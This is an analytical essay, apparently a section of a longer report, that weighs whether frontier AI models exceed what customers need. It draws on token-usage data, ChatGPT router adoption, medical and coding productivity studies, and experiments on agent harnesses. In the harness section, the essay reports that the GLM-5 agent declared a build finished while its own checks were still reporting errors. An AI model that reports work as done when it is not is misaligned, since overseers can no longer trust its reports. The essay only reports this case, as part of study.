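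Some customers do settle on a model. *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), looks at developers who adopted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when it launched in June 2025. Almost 35% were still using it five months later, while those who arrived in the autumn soon left. The firm thinks the early group had found a model that could finally do their job. These developers may no longer need a smarter model, but 35% is low by the standards of business software, where Tunguz assumes that around 90% of customers stay over the same period.

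Tunguz expects large companies to increasingly concentrate their spending on one or two suppliers and keep using the first model that does a job well. Tunguz also says that more of the start-ups in the firm's portfolio now use smaller, specially trained or open-weight models by default. Investors in companies that build on AI benefit from cheap models, and start-ups watch their costs more closely than most buyers. Still, a company that has built a working product around a cheap model will want a clear reason to switch models.

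### Selland's attempt to measure overshooting

*Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) tries to detect overshooting directly, using about six weeks of daily OpenRouter data from August and September 2026. Roughly 80% of tokens went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3% went to models priced at $5 or more.

Only 57% of the same traffic went to models with an output price under $1, and 10.5% went to models above $5. Developers charge more for output than for input, and reasoning models produce a lot of output, so a low input price can make a model look cheaper than it is.

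At first Selland seemed to have found clear evidence of overshooting, because customers appeared to be abandoning expensive models as the theory predicts. The share of tokens going to models priced at $5 and above fell from 6.1% to 2.4% in five weeks, and their token volume fell by 34% while the whole market grew by 68%.

But on 18 August one developer had cut the price of one model from $5 to $2.50, and four days later to $2. This moved 1.64 trillion tokens a week out of the expensive group, more than the group's total decline of 1.53 trillion. With that model counted at its old price, the group's volume would have risen by about 2%, so customers hadn't abandoned the group. Its share would still have fallen, to about 3.7% by Selland's weekly totals, because use of cheaper models was growing so fast.

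Two other false alarms came from the way OpenRouter publishes its data. Several expensive models seemed to drop to zero tokens because they had fallen out of the top 50 list. Four models that left the list had handled 1.07 trillion tokens a week, and their successors handled 1.09 trillion when they arrived. OpenRouter also lists the price charged by a model's current main host, so the listed price can change when traffic moves between hosts. One popular model's listed price crossed the 10-cent line seven times in forty days, each time moving 8% to 14% of the day's tokens into a different price group.

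Selland concludes that nobody can yet answer the question from usage data. Overshooting depends on how much capability customers need, and these figures measure only how much they choose. Companies may choose more than they need because, in Selland's words, "nobody gets fired for buying the expensive option". They may also choose less, as Goedecke's team did when its sign-ups were failing silently, and the data would still show that team as a satisfied user of a cheap model.

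The same objection applies to most of the evidence from OpenRouter and Vercel. The share of tokens going to non-frontier models (84%) and the share of spending going to Anthropic (65%) don't show how capable a model the work needed.

Selland proposes a test to find the cheapest model that can do each of the jobs businesses commonly give to AI, such as extracting fields from documents, classifying text and writing database queries. The tester gives each job to every model, from the most capable to the least. The tester sets and publishes the pass mark before seeing any results. Otherwise the choice of mark could decide the answer, because a small model might pass at 95% accuracy when only a frontier model passes at 99%.

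The right pass mark depends on how much mistakes cost. At the average prices Tunguz gives, a task that uses 2,000 tokens costs a tenth of a cent on the popular cheap models and four cents on Fable 5. If a mistake costs $1 to fix, Fable 5 is worth using only if it prevents about four mistakes in every hundred tasks. If a mistake costs $100, preventing one in every 2,500 tasks is enough. The right pass mark for the same job can therefore differ between companies, so a useful test would report results for several pass marks.

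Selland's examples are also short, easy-to-check jobs, where cheap models are most likely to pass. A test of the claim about most buyers would also have to include long agent tasks and weight each job by what customers spend on it. Even then, it would cover only the jobs that companies already give to AI.

### What ChatGPT users chose

Most people who use AI never see a price per token. ChatGPT's users pay nothing or a flat monthly fee, and the main drawback of a smarter answer for them is a longer wait, because a reasoning model generates intermediate reasoning before it replies. Altman wrote on X in August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out, that fewer than 1% of free users and only 7% of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan had used a reasoning model on a given day before the launch.

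GPT-5 came with a router, software that decided whether each question needed the reasoning model. The share of people using reasoning models quickly rose to 7% among free users and 24% among Plus subscribers. Much of the earlier low use was therefore probably due to the interface, which made people choose from a menu of models with names like 4o and o3 that gave little hint of which was smarter. Free users also had limited access to the reasoning models.

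OpenAI removed the router for most ChatGPT users in December 2025. Free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan, got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default, though they could still turn on reasoning themselves. WIRED, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the router had hurt ChatGPT's daily user numbers. OpenAI may also have wanted to save money, since reasoning takes more computing and free users don't pay for it.

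This is fairly good evidence for Altman's claim that models had saturated chat, at least among casual users. Many of them seem to prefer a quick answer to a better one. But the wait may have put them off, and a model that reasoned just as well in two seconds could have kept them. The router also made mistakes about which questions were hard, so some people waited for answers that were no better.

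## Is integration, rather than intelligence, what holds AI back now?

ChatGPT may already be as smart as many of its casual users want. A common explanation for why some companies have got little out of AI is that the models are smart enough but nobody has connected them properly to the work. If that is right, developers would do better to work on integration now, even if smarter models would be useful later. The opposite explanation is that the models still can't do the work, and companies blame integration for the models' mistakes.

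### What integration consists of

Suppose a cleaning company wants to bid on a three-year contract to clean a city's schools. The city requires a price, a staffing plan, safety records, references and proof of insurance by a fixed date. A frontier model that sees only the city's invitation can write a fluent bid in minutes, but it would have to make up the price.

To work out a real price, the model needs data, such as what the company pays its cleaners and how long a school of a given size takes to clean. These figures may be spread across a payroll system, a few spreadsheets and a manager's memory. The model also needs permission to use the data and to act for the company. The owner may not want everyone who can open the assistant to find out what their colleagues earn. The owner may also let the assistant fill in the city's online form but not submit a binding offer.

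Models also depend on the harness for memory. If the company lost its last bid because the staffing plan left no cover for illness, a new employee would soon hear about it. A model gets this information only if the harness has stored it and retrieves it at the right moment.

Then somebody has to check that the price covers the wages and that the bid answers every requirement. If the finance director approves bids only on Fridays, a draft finished on Monday gains nothing until the company changes that routine. If the bid promises 40 cleaners and the company can supply only 30, the company pays the penalty, so whoever is responsible for that will want to read the bid before signing it.

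Suppose a bid used to take 40 hours of staff time: 8 to collect the figures, 20 to write, 8 to check and 4 to approve. If a model cuts the writing to one hour, the bid takes 21 hours, and even perfect, instant writing would save only one more. Connecting the model to the company's records might save seven hours of collecting, and a more accurate model might save four hours of checking. The company would now gain much more from integration and accuracy than from better writing.

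### OpenAI's capability overhang

OpenAI made the case for integration in January 2026, in two documents that define capability overhang differently. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. One gap can close while the other remains. For example, the cleaning company might use every feature of ChatGPT on its bids and still win no contracts.

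OpenAI has figures only for the first gap. It counts the reasoning tokens that ChatGPT Plus subscribers use. A subscriber at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI's employees average 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. The leading countries use three times as many per person as the lagging ones, and the highest averages are in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam. Even among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% have never used data analysis and 14% have never used reasoning.

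The sevenfold figure compares heavy users with typical users, but it doesn't measure how much of the models' capability either group uses. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy for that reason. A gap like this would exist even if everybody used AI as much as they needed. An accountant probably uses spreadsheets more than seven times as much as a florist, but that doesn't mean the florist is missing out. Reasoning tokens also measure effort rather than results, so a company would count as a heavy user even if it had a model reason at length about simple tasks.

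To support its claim that deeper use helps, OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people who like a tool are likely both to use it more and to think well of it. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI's usage figures don't show a gain in productivity, let alone a causal link. The 19% who have never used data analysis may have no data to analyse. heise online adds that AI may not be ready for use everywhere, and that OpenAI would benefit most if people used AI more.

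Benedict Evans accepts that people use ChatGPT little but blames the product. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he calls talk of a capability gap "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning a product that customers clearly want. Only 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day on average. Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, attributes the low use to workers giving AI tasks that are too small or too big. Evans thinks it at least as likely that people don't know what to type into an empty box, or that a chatbot is the wrong product for what they need, however good the model is.

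Evans's version supports the forecast better than OpenAI's, because it implies that a better product would help where a better model or more training might not. Neither Evans nor OpenAI has data on why people use AI so little. Someone who tried ChatGPT on a tender, got a wrong price and gave up would look the same in the usage figures as someone who never thought of trying.

### Medical advice with and without a person

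An experiment at the University of Oxford is much better evidence because it tested the same models on the same cases with and without human users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

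Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 answers from each of the four groups. They also gave the full case descriptions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
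|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the level of care about as well as the model users did, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a correct condition.

The transcripts show roughly where the knowledge was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full description. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. The models suggested 2.2 possible conditions on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants were hardly any better at picking the right ones, as only 39% of the conditions they chose were correct. Two people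 described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

So a model able to give the right answer can still fail to help the person using it. The experiment can't show how much of this problem a better interface would fix and how much would take a better model. A form that asked for every symptom might have helped. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors ask the right questions, and a model that did the same might have helped too. The cleaning company's owner might likewise forget to mention that the company pays its staff for travel between schools, which a good consultant would ask about.

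Intelligence was also a limit. Even when the models were given all the facts, they chose the wrong level of care more than 40% of the time.

The models are also old, since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, before thinking models were widely available. They expect newer models to do better on medical tests but don't know whether people using them would. When they replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore easily miss the difficulty real people have using it.

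More recent tests do not involve real patients. A 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The emergencies were written descriptions, so no user could have left out details.

But part of such a failure can come from the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compares formats on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were right 63.6% of the time in a constrained format and 70.1% in a more natural one. One of the structured prompts makes the model choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first. Even in the more natural format, the models still got about three in ten answers wrong.

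### More code, but not many more releases

Programmers have integrated AI further into their daily work than most people, so their output gives some idea of what happens when a company integrates it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked developers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. Across 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests per developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

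To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to developers whose use didn't change in the same months. Their cautious estimate is that AI use raised output 1.46-fold, compared with a 2.09-fold rise across the company. The rest of the rise happened for everyone at once in early 2026, and could have come from better models or from something unrelated to AI.

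Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as they used it more. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, and light users gained nothing. That fits the idea that people have to learn to use AI, but productive developers would also use it more because they have more work to give it.

The company also had to change how it reviewed code. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. AI tools reviewed about 19% of pull requests before the increase and 84% after it. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure misses slower damage such as code that nobody understands any more. A cleaning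 company that doubled its bids would also have to hire more people to check them or check them less.

The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. Poor integration could explain the difference, since old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, but limited capability could equally explain it if old code is harder to change without breaking something. The study can't separate the two explanations, and the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

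Pull requests are still only proposals. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work all the way to releases, the numbered versions that developers package for users. (Demirer also led the study of OpenRouter's customers.) They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The combined effects of autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent were:

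| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These totals add up the separate effects of the three kinds of tool. Demirer and colleagues measured those effects partly on different people, so no single group of developers saw its commits rise by 180%. AI may also write longer code than necessary, which would inflate the first row. But the same pattern of shrinking gains appears for each kind of tool that the researchers could follow through to releases.

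Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more of one hardly makes up for a lack of the other. In Kording and Marinescu's formula, where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), this corresponds to ρ = −3. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling AI's contribution to one stage raises that stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited contribution raises it by only 26%.

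Customers may be a further bottleneck. Since mid-2025, developers have published many more new apps on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and somewhat more on Google Play. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of these, or on SourceForge, the fourth marketplace Demirer and colleagues examined. Either the extra apps aren't very good or people haven't found them. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

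A human bottleneck can reflect the models' limits rather than a failure of integration, though. Companies need reviewers largely because AI makes mistakes, and Demirer and colleagues accept that models whose code needed less review would ease the bottleneck.

They also have some evidence that better models were still raising output. Among developers who started using Anthropic's Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the tool's effect on commits fell and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. If these developers had simply been learning to use the tool, the effect should have grown gradually.

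He and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI users at their company gained no more than non-users after any model release. But only 36 developers there were still working without AI after the last release, so the comparison is imprecise. It also can't detect an improvement that reached everybody in the same month. The evidence from early adopters is therefore more persuasive, though Anthropic was also improving the Claude Code software during this period, so the model may not account for all of their gains.

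### Adoption and profits

Most companies are far from this stage. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function, based on a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms use AI more. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing. By December 2026, a quarter of firms were using AI, according to Census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

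Low adoption fits either explanation, so firms' reasons for not adopting AI matter more. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives around the end of 2025. Among firms that hadn't invested in AI that year, 42% said the technology was too immature, 36% said their staff weren't trained to use it, 36% worried about privacy, 33% were unsure what it could do, and only 18% said it was too expensive.

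The most common complaint is about the technology, and the next two are about integration. "Immature" could describe either a model that makes too many mistakes or a product that doesn't yet work with the company's accounting software. These executives hadn't invested in AI, so many of them were presumably judging it without first-hand experience.

Executives across the whole sample, including those at firms that hadn't invested in AI, estimated on average that it had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. But their own estimates of its effect on revenue and staff numbers imply a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue will probably come later. The executives may also have been too optimistic, as the cleaning company's owner might be after seeing how quickly AI produces a draft.

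McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, put the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit at 37%. That share had not risen, even though models had become far more capable. If a lack of intelligence had been the main obstacle, more companies should have started to report an effect. This slightly favours integration as the explanation. But the figure counts companies, not money, so it wouldn't change even if the companies already benefiting gained ten times as much. Competition can also pass the gains on to customers. If every cleaning company uses AI to prepare cheaper bids for city contracts, the city saves money and the companies' profits don't change.

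### Failures at the work itself

Surveys of companies don't separate the effects of the model from the effects of everything around it. Tests based on realistic work tasks remove most of the organisation's influence, and models still often fail them.

One such test is FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026. It grades AI-written changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would merge them, a stricter standard than whether the code runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November. The test involves no budget approval or staff training, so slow organisations can't explain the failures. Some failures may still come from missing information, because maintainers have preferences they have never written down. The score also depends on the harness, not only on the model.

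In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI also tried this with its own work. It gave real tasks from the organisation to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Epoch evaluates AI models for a living, so a lack of training in how to use them is unlikely to explain the result. But employees spend months learning what their colleagues want, and the result doesn't show whether the models lacked that background or lacked judgement. It also comes from a single research organisation, whose work may be harder or easier for AI than most.

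Some failures only look like interface problems. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz reports that most of the feedback has been negative, and thinks people feel they "mostly have enough artificial intelligence, thank you very much" and would now like some wisdom. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman conceded that OpenAI has more work to do on making its models nice to work with.

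A new chat window wouldn't fix a model that misreads requests, even though users asking for something other than intelligence sounds like the forecast coming true. Instructions in the harness might help, but OpenAI would probably have to train the model differently. Understanding what someone wants is part of a model's raw capability, even if nobody would call it intelligence.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is more enthusiastic about frontier models. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The gaps no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe and presumably harder to check for. The cleaning company's manager can look up whether an insurance certificate exists, but is less likely to notice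 that a well-written staffing plan would annoy the city's head teachers.

### What a smarter model could do about integration

A smarter model could take over some of the integration. It could notice that the wage figures were missing, look for them in the spreadsheets and ask the owner about travel time. It could check its own bid against the city's requirements. The company that He and colleagues studied has already handed much of its code review to AI and begun letting some changes through without human approval.

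Permission and responsibility are different, because people have to grant them. The executives who worried about privacy might worry as much about a smarter model, or more. After a long record of correct bids, the cleaning company's owner might stop reading every page, but would still be liable for a bad bid.

Better integration can also give a company more reason to pay for a smarter model. In the tender example, a bid took 21 hours once a model did the writing. If a more accurate model then halved the 8 hours of checking, a bid would take 17 hours, and the same staff could prepare about 24% more bids. If the company first connected the model to its records, a bid would take 14 hours. Halving the checking would then cut that to 10 hours, and the same staff could prepare 40% more bids.

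## Can better software around a model replace a better model, and the reverse?

Whether developers can shift effort from models to integration depends on how much a better harness, the software around a model, adds to models of different ability. If it adds the same to every model, harness and model are separate. If it adds less to a smarter model, they are substitutes, and a developer can make up for less of one with more of the other. If it adds more to a smarter model, they are complements, and every improvement to the harness gives buyers another reason to want a better model. People who expect developers to turn to integration usually assume that the two are separate, so that effort can move freely between them.

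### One turn of the loop

Each turn of an agent's loop starts with the context, which is everything the harness gives the model: instructions, tool descriptions, the task and a record of the work so far. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to download a file. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the context and may check it before the next turn.

*Self-Harness* (2026) describes how a small edit to the harness changed the way the open-weight model GLM-5 built POV-Ray, a graphics program, from its source code. Before the edit, the model used much of its budget on long downloads, then declared the job finished although its own checks kept reporting errors. After the edit, it worked in short stages, examined the downloaded archive before continuing, and repaired the failed check before finishing. A smarter model might have worked that way without the edit, which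 is why a better harness and a better model can replace each other.

### The same model in different harnesses

The best-known experiment, from December 2025, used CORE-Bench, a test that gives an agent the code and data behind a scientific paper and has it run the code and answer questions about the results. The team behind Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard had reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the team's standard harness for the test. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and it scored 78%. The team confirmed the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

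Carlini also found that the grading program had rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences and that some questions had more than one valid reading. The team marked eight answers correct by hand and removed a task whose data was no longer online, which raised the score from 78% to 95%. The harness accounts for the earlier rise from 42% to 78%. The better harness was also cheaper. The leaderboard's pages *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* put the cost of the whole test at $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent, although *CORE-Bench Hard* warns that these costs ignore the discount for cached text.

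The other Claude models responded quite differently to the change (all scores are from before the corrections):

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

In the CORE-Agent harness, Opus 4.5 did worse than its predecessor. A company that had built its product on CORE-Agent would have concluded that the new model wasn't worth adopting, when the harness was the problem. The same thing may have happened to Fin, which found newer Claude models no better in a product it had built around Sonnet 4.0.

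The leaderboard team doesn't know why Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) makes the second explanation more plausible. METR normally measures time horizons with its own general-purpose harnesses. One of them, ReAct, only lets the model act, see the result and act again. METR reran its tests with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and neither product did better than METR's harnesses. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give, and Codex beat METR's other harness, Triframe, in only 14.5%.

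The comparison may be a little unfair to the commercial harnesses, because their developers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5 instead of the version OpenAI had trained for Codex. Still, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code did far better than it did in CORE-Agent on one set of tasks, but only about as well as it did in a very simple loop on another. CORE-Agent seems to have hurt Opus 4.5's performance more than Claude Code improved it.

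Most harness comparisons are also weak because researchers run each combination of model and harness only once. Agents don't do the same thing every time, so some of the difference is luck. To measure how much, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single tool) and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On 45 hard software repairs, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did running the same harness again. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%.

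No harness was best for all the models. Liu and Han calculate that a test of 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference between harnesses only about half the time. CORE-Bench also has 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's nine-point loss in Claude Code amounts to four tasks and could easily be luck. Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is less likely to be.

The choice of harness did affect some results. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. When one of the model's replies reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Such faults are easy to fix once somebody notices them.

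Harnesses differed more in cost. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, though Claude Code didn't solve detectably more tasks. A good harness can therefore save a buyer a lot of money even when it doesn't make the model more capable.

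### Substitutes or complements?

The table below compares two models, each with two harnesses, on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The plain harness is Terminus 2. The better one comes from an automated search described in *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026). A coding agent wrote new harnesses, tested them, and read the code, scores and logs of all the earlier attempts before trying again. A typical search goes through about 60 harnesses in a few hours.

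| | Plain harness | Better harness | Gain from harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 28.3% | 37.6% | 9.3 points |
| Stronger model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.9% | 76.4% | 13.5 points |
| **Gain from model** | 34.6 points | 38.8 points | |

Model and harness are complements here, because the last column shows that the stronger model gains 4.2 points more from the better harness than the weaker model does. If they were substitutes, the stronger model would gain less, and if their effects were independent, both models would gain the same amount. Likewise, the bottom row shows that switching to the stronger model adds 4.2 points more in the better harness.

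That is fewer than four tasks, however, and could be due to luck. Lee and colleagues also searched for the harness on the same 89 tasks they used for the final scores, so it might do less well on new ones. But Terminus-KIRA, a harness that people wrote, shows the same pattern. Compared with the plain harness, it raised Haiku's score by 5.4 points and Opus's by 11.8.

The better harness increased the number of tasks Haiku completed by 33% and the number Opus completed by 21%, so the weaker model gained more in relative terms. But percentage points are a better measure for a company that earns a fixed amount per completed task, as Fin does.

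The table also shows that, on these tasks, a buyer could not get the stronger model's results by putting the weaker one in a better harness. Haiku scored 34.6 points below Opus in the plain harness, and the better harness raised Haiku's score by only 9.3 points, about a quarter of that gap.

The answer differs for other kinds of work. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found that harness and model were substitutes when the task was repairing reported bugs. Replacing mini-SWE-agent with OpenHands, a more elaborate harness, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 13.6 points but a stronger model's by only 5.5. On more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, only the more capable models could reliably use a complex harness. Bug repairs follow much the same steps each time, so people can write those steps down for a model that wouldn't think of them. The steps for creating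 a new program are harder to write down in advance.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as collecting job applicants' documents. Models with higher average scores generally varied less between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, scored between 66.5 and 73.1, while Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, scored between 25.9 and 65.1. Qwen3.8-27B did best in OpenCode, where it nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest score, but OpenCode was its worst harness on Liu and Han's repairs. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares 66 pairings of model and harness, also finds that a model's best harness changes with the task.

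Those scores give partial credit, but the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completed in full still varied by 9 percentage points between harnesses. In one case, an applicant had sent a revised résumé along with a declaration that was still valid. In the Hermes harness, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the applicant an unnecessary reminder. It then checked the files it had downloaded, which were fine. In the Goose harness, the same model kept both documents. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so luck may explain some of these differences.

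### Models that differ a little and models that differ a lot

Researchers disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more on long tasks. In one standard harness, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro, another test of software repairs. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points.

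Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, based on a much larger experiment. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in both Terminus-2 and its developer's own harness. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

The two findings are compatible because the studies compared different things. Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to frontier models of similar ability, while Shi and colleagues included small, cheap models such as GPT-5 nano. Shi and colleagues also used only competent harnesses, which makes the harness look less important than it would in a test that included a bad one. A company choosing between the two best models may well gain more from improving its harness than from picking the better model, but a good harness usually can't make a cheap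 model perform like a frontier one.

Better software can sometimes make up for a model's weakness. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build harnesses, the software around a model, for the weaker GPT-5.4 mini. The tests were puzzles about what different characters know and believe. The strong models saw 5% of the questions with answers, and the best harness raised the weak model's average score from 49% to 91%. Most of the gain came from moving work from the model into ordinary code, which could keep track of who had seen what. On one of the four tests, the strong models found they could reduce the questions to fixed rules.

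So a harness can replace intelligence almost completely if the work is regular enough for someone to write a program for it. The buyer needs a frontier model once, to write the program, and can then run a cheap model thousands of times. Much routine office work is probably this regular, which supports the claim that cheap models can be good enough for many jobs. But a person or model had to be smart enough to find the rules, and the remaining errors were concentrated in the puzzles with the most layers of beliefs about beliefs.

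Working on a harness also has diminishing returns. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker et al., 2026) asked frontier models to improve harnesses of different quality. On Terminal-Bench, the models closed 13% of the remaining gap to a perfect score when they started from a very simple harness, but only 2% when they started from OpenCode. A developer who works only on harnesses could therefore run out of easy gains quite soon, at least on tasks like these.

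### Do smarter models absorb the harness?

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first, but that general methods using more computing power eventually overtake those systems. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition. Much of the software around a model also contains human knowledge. For example, a developer who notices that a model forgets to run the tests adds an instruction to run them. If Sutton's pattern holds, the next model will run them without the instruction.

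Some developers have found that they could remove parts of the software around a model. Zhang and colleagues list a case in which Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Pharos, a system for research mathematics, does without several components of Danus, another such system. Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard repairs with Claude Code's file-editing tools removed, with its command line removed, and with a version of Claude Code from a year earlier. In each test, the model stayed within one task of its usual result. A model doesn't need a special file-editing tool if it can edit files by typing commands.

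*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* suggests that components that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as step-by-step instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve. Components that organise the work, such as giving each agent a limited context or a separate role, don't obviously depend on how smart the model is. Any task too long for a model's context will also need software to store what doesn't fit. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models improved.

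There is also a theoretical reason why models might not absorb everything the software around them does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers harnesses that search through possible solutions and backtrack from dead ends. It shows that a model can be capable of every step of such a search and still be unable to reproduce the whole search by itself, much as someone who can do each step of a long division in their head may still need paper to complete it. A larger model or one that writes out more of its reasoning might manage, but both cost more to run, and ordinary software can keep track of a search for almost nothing.

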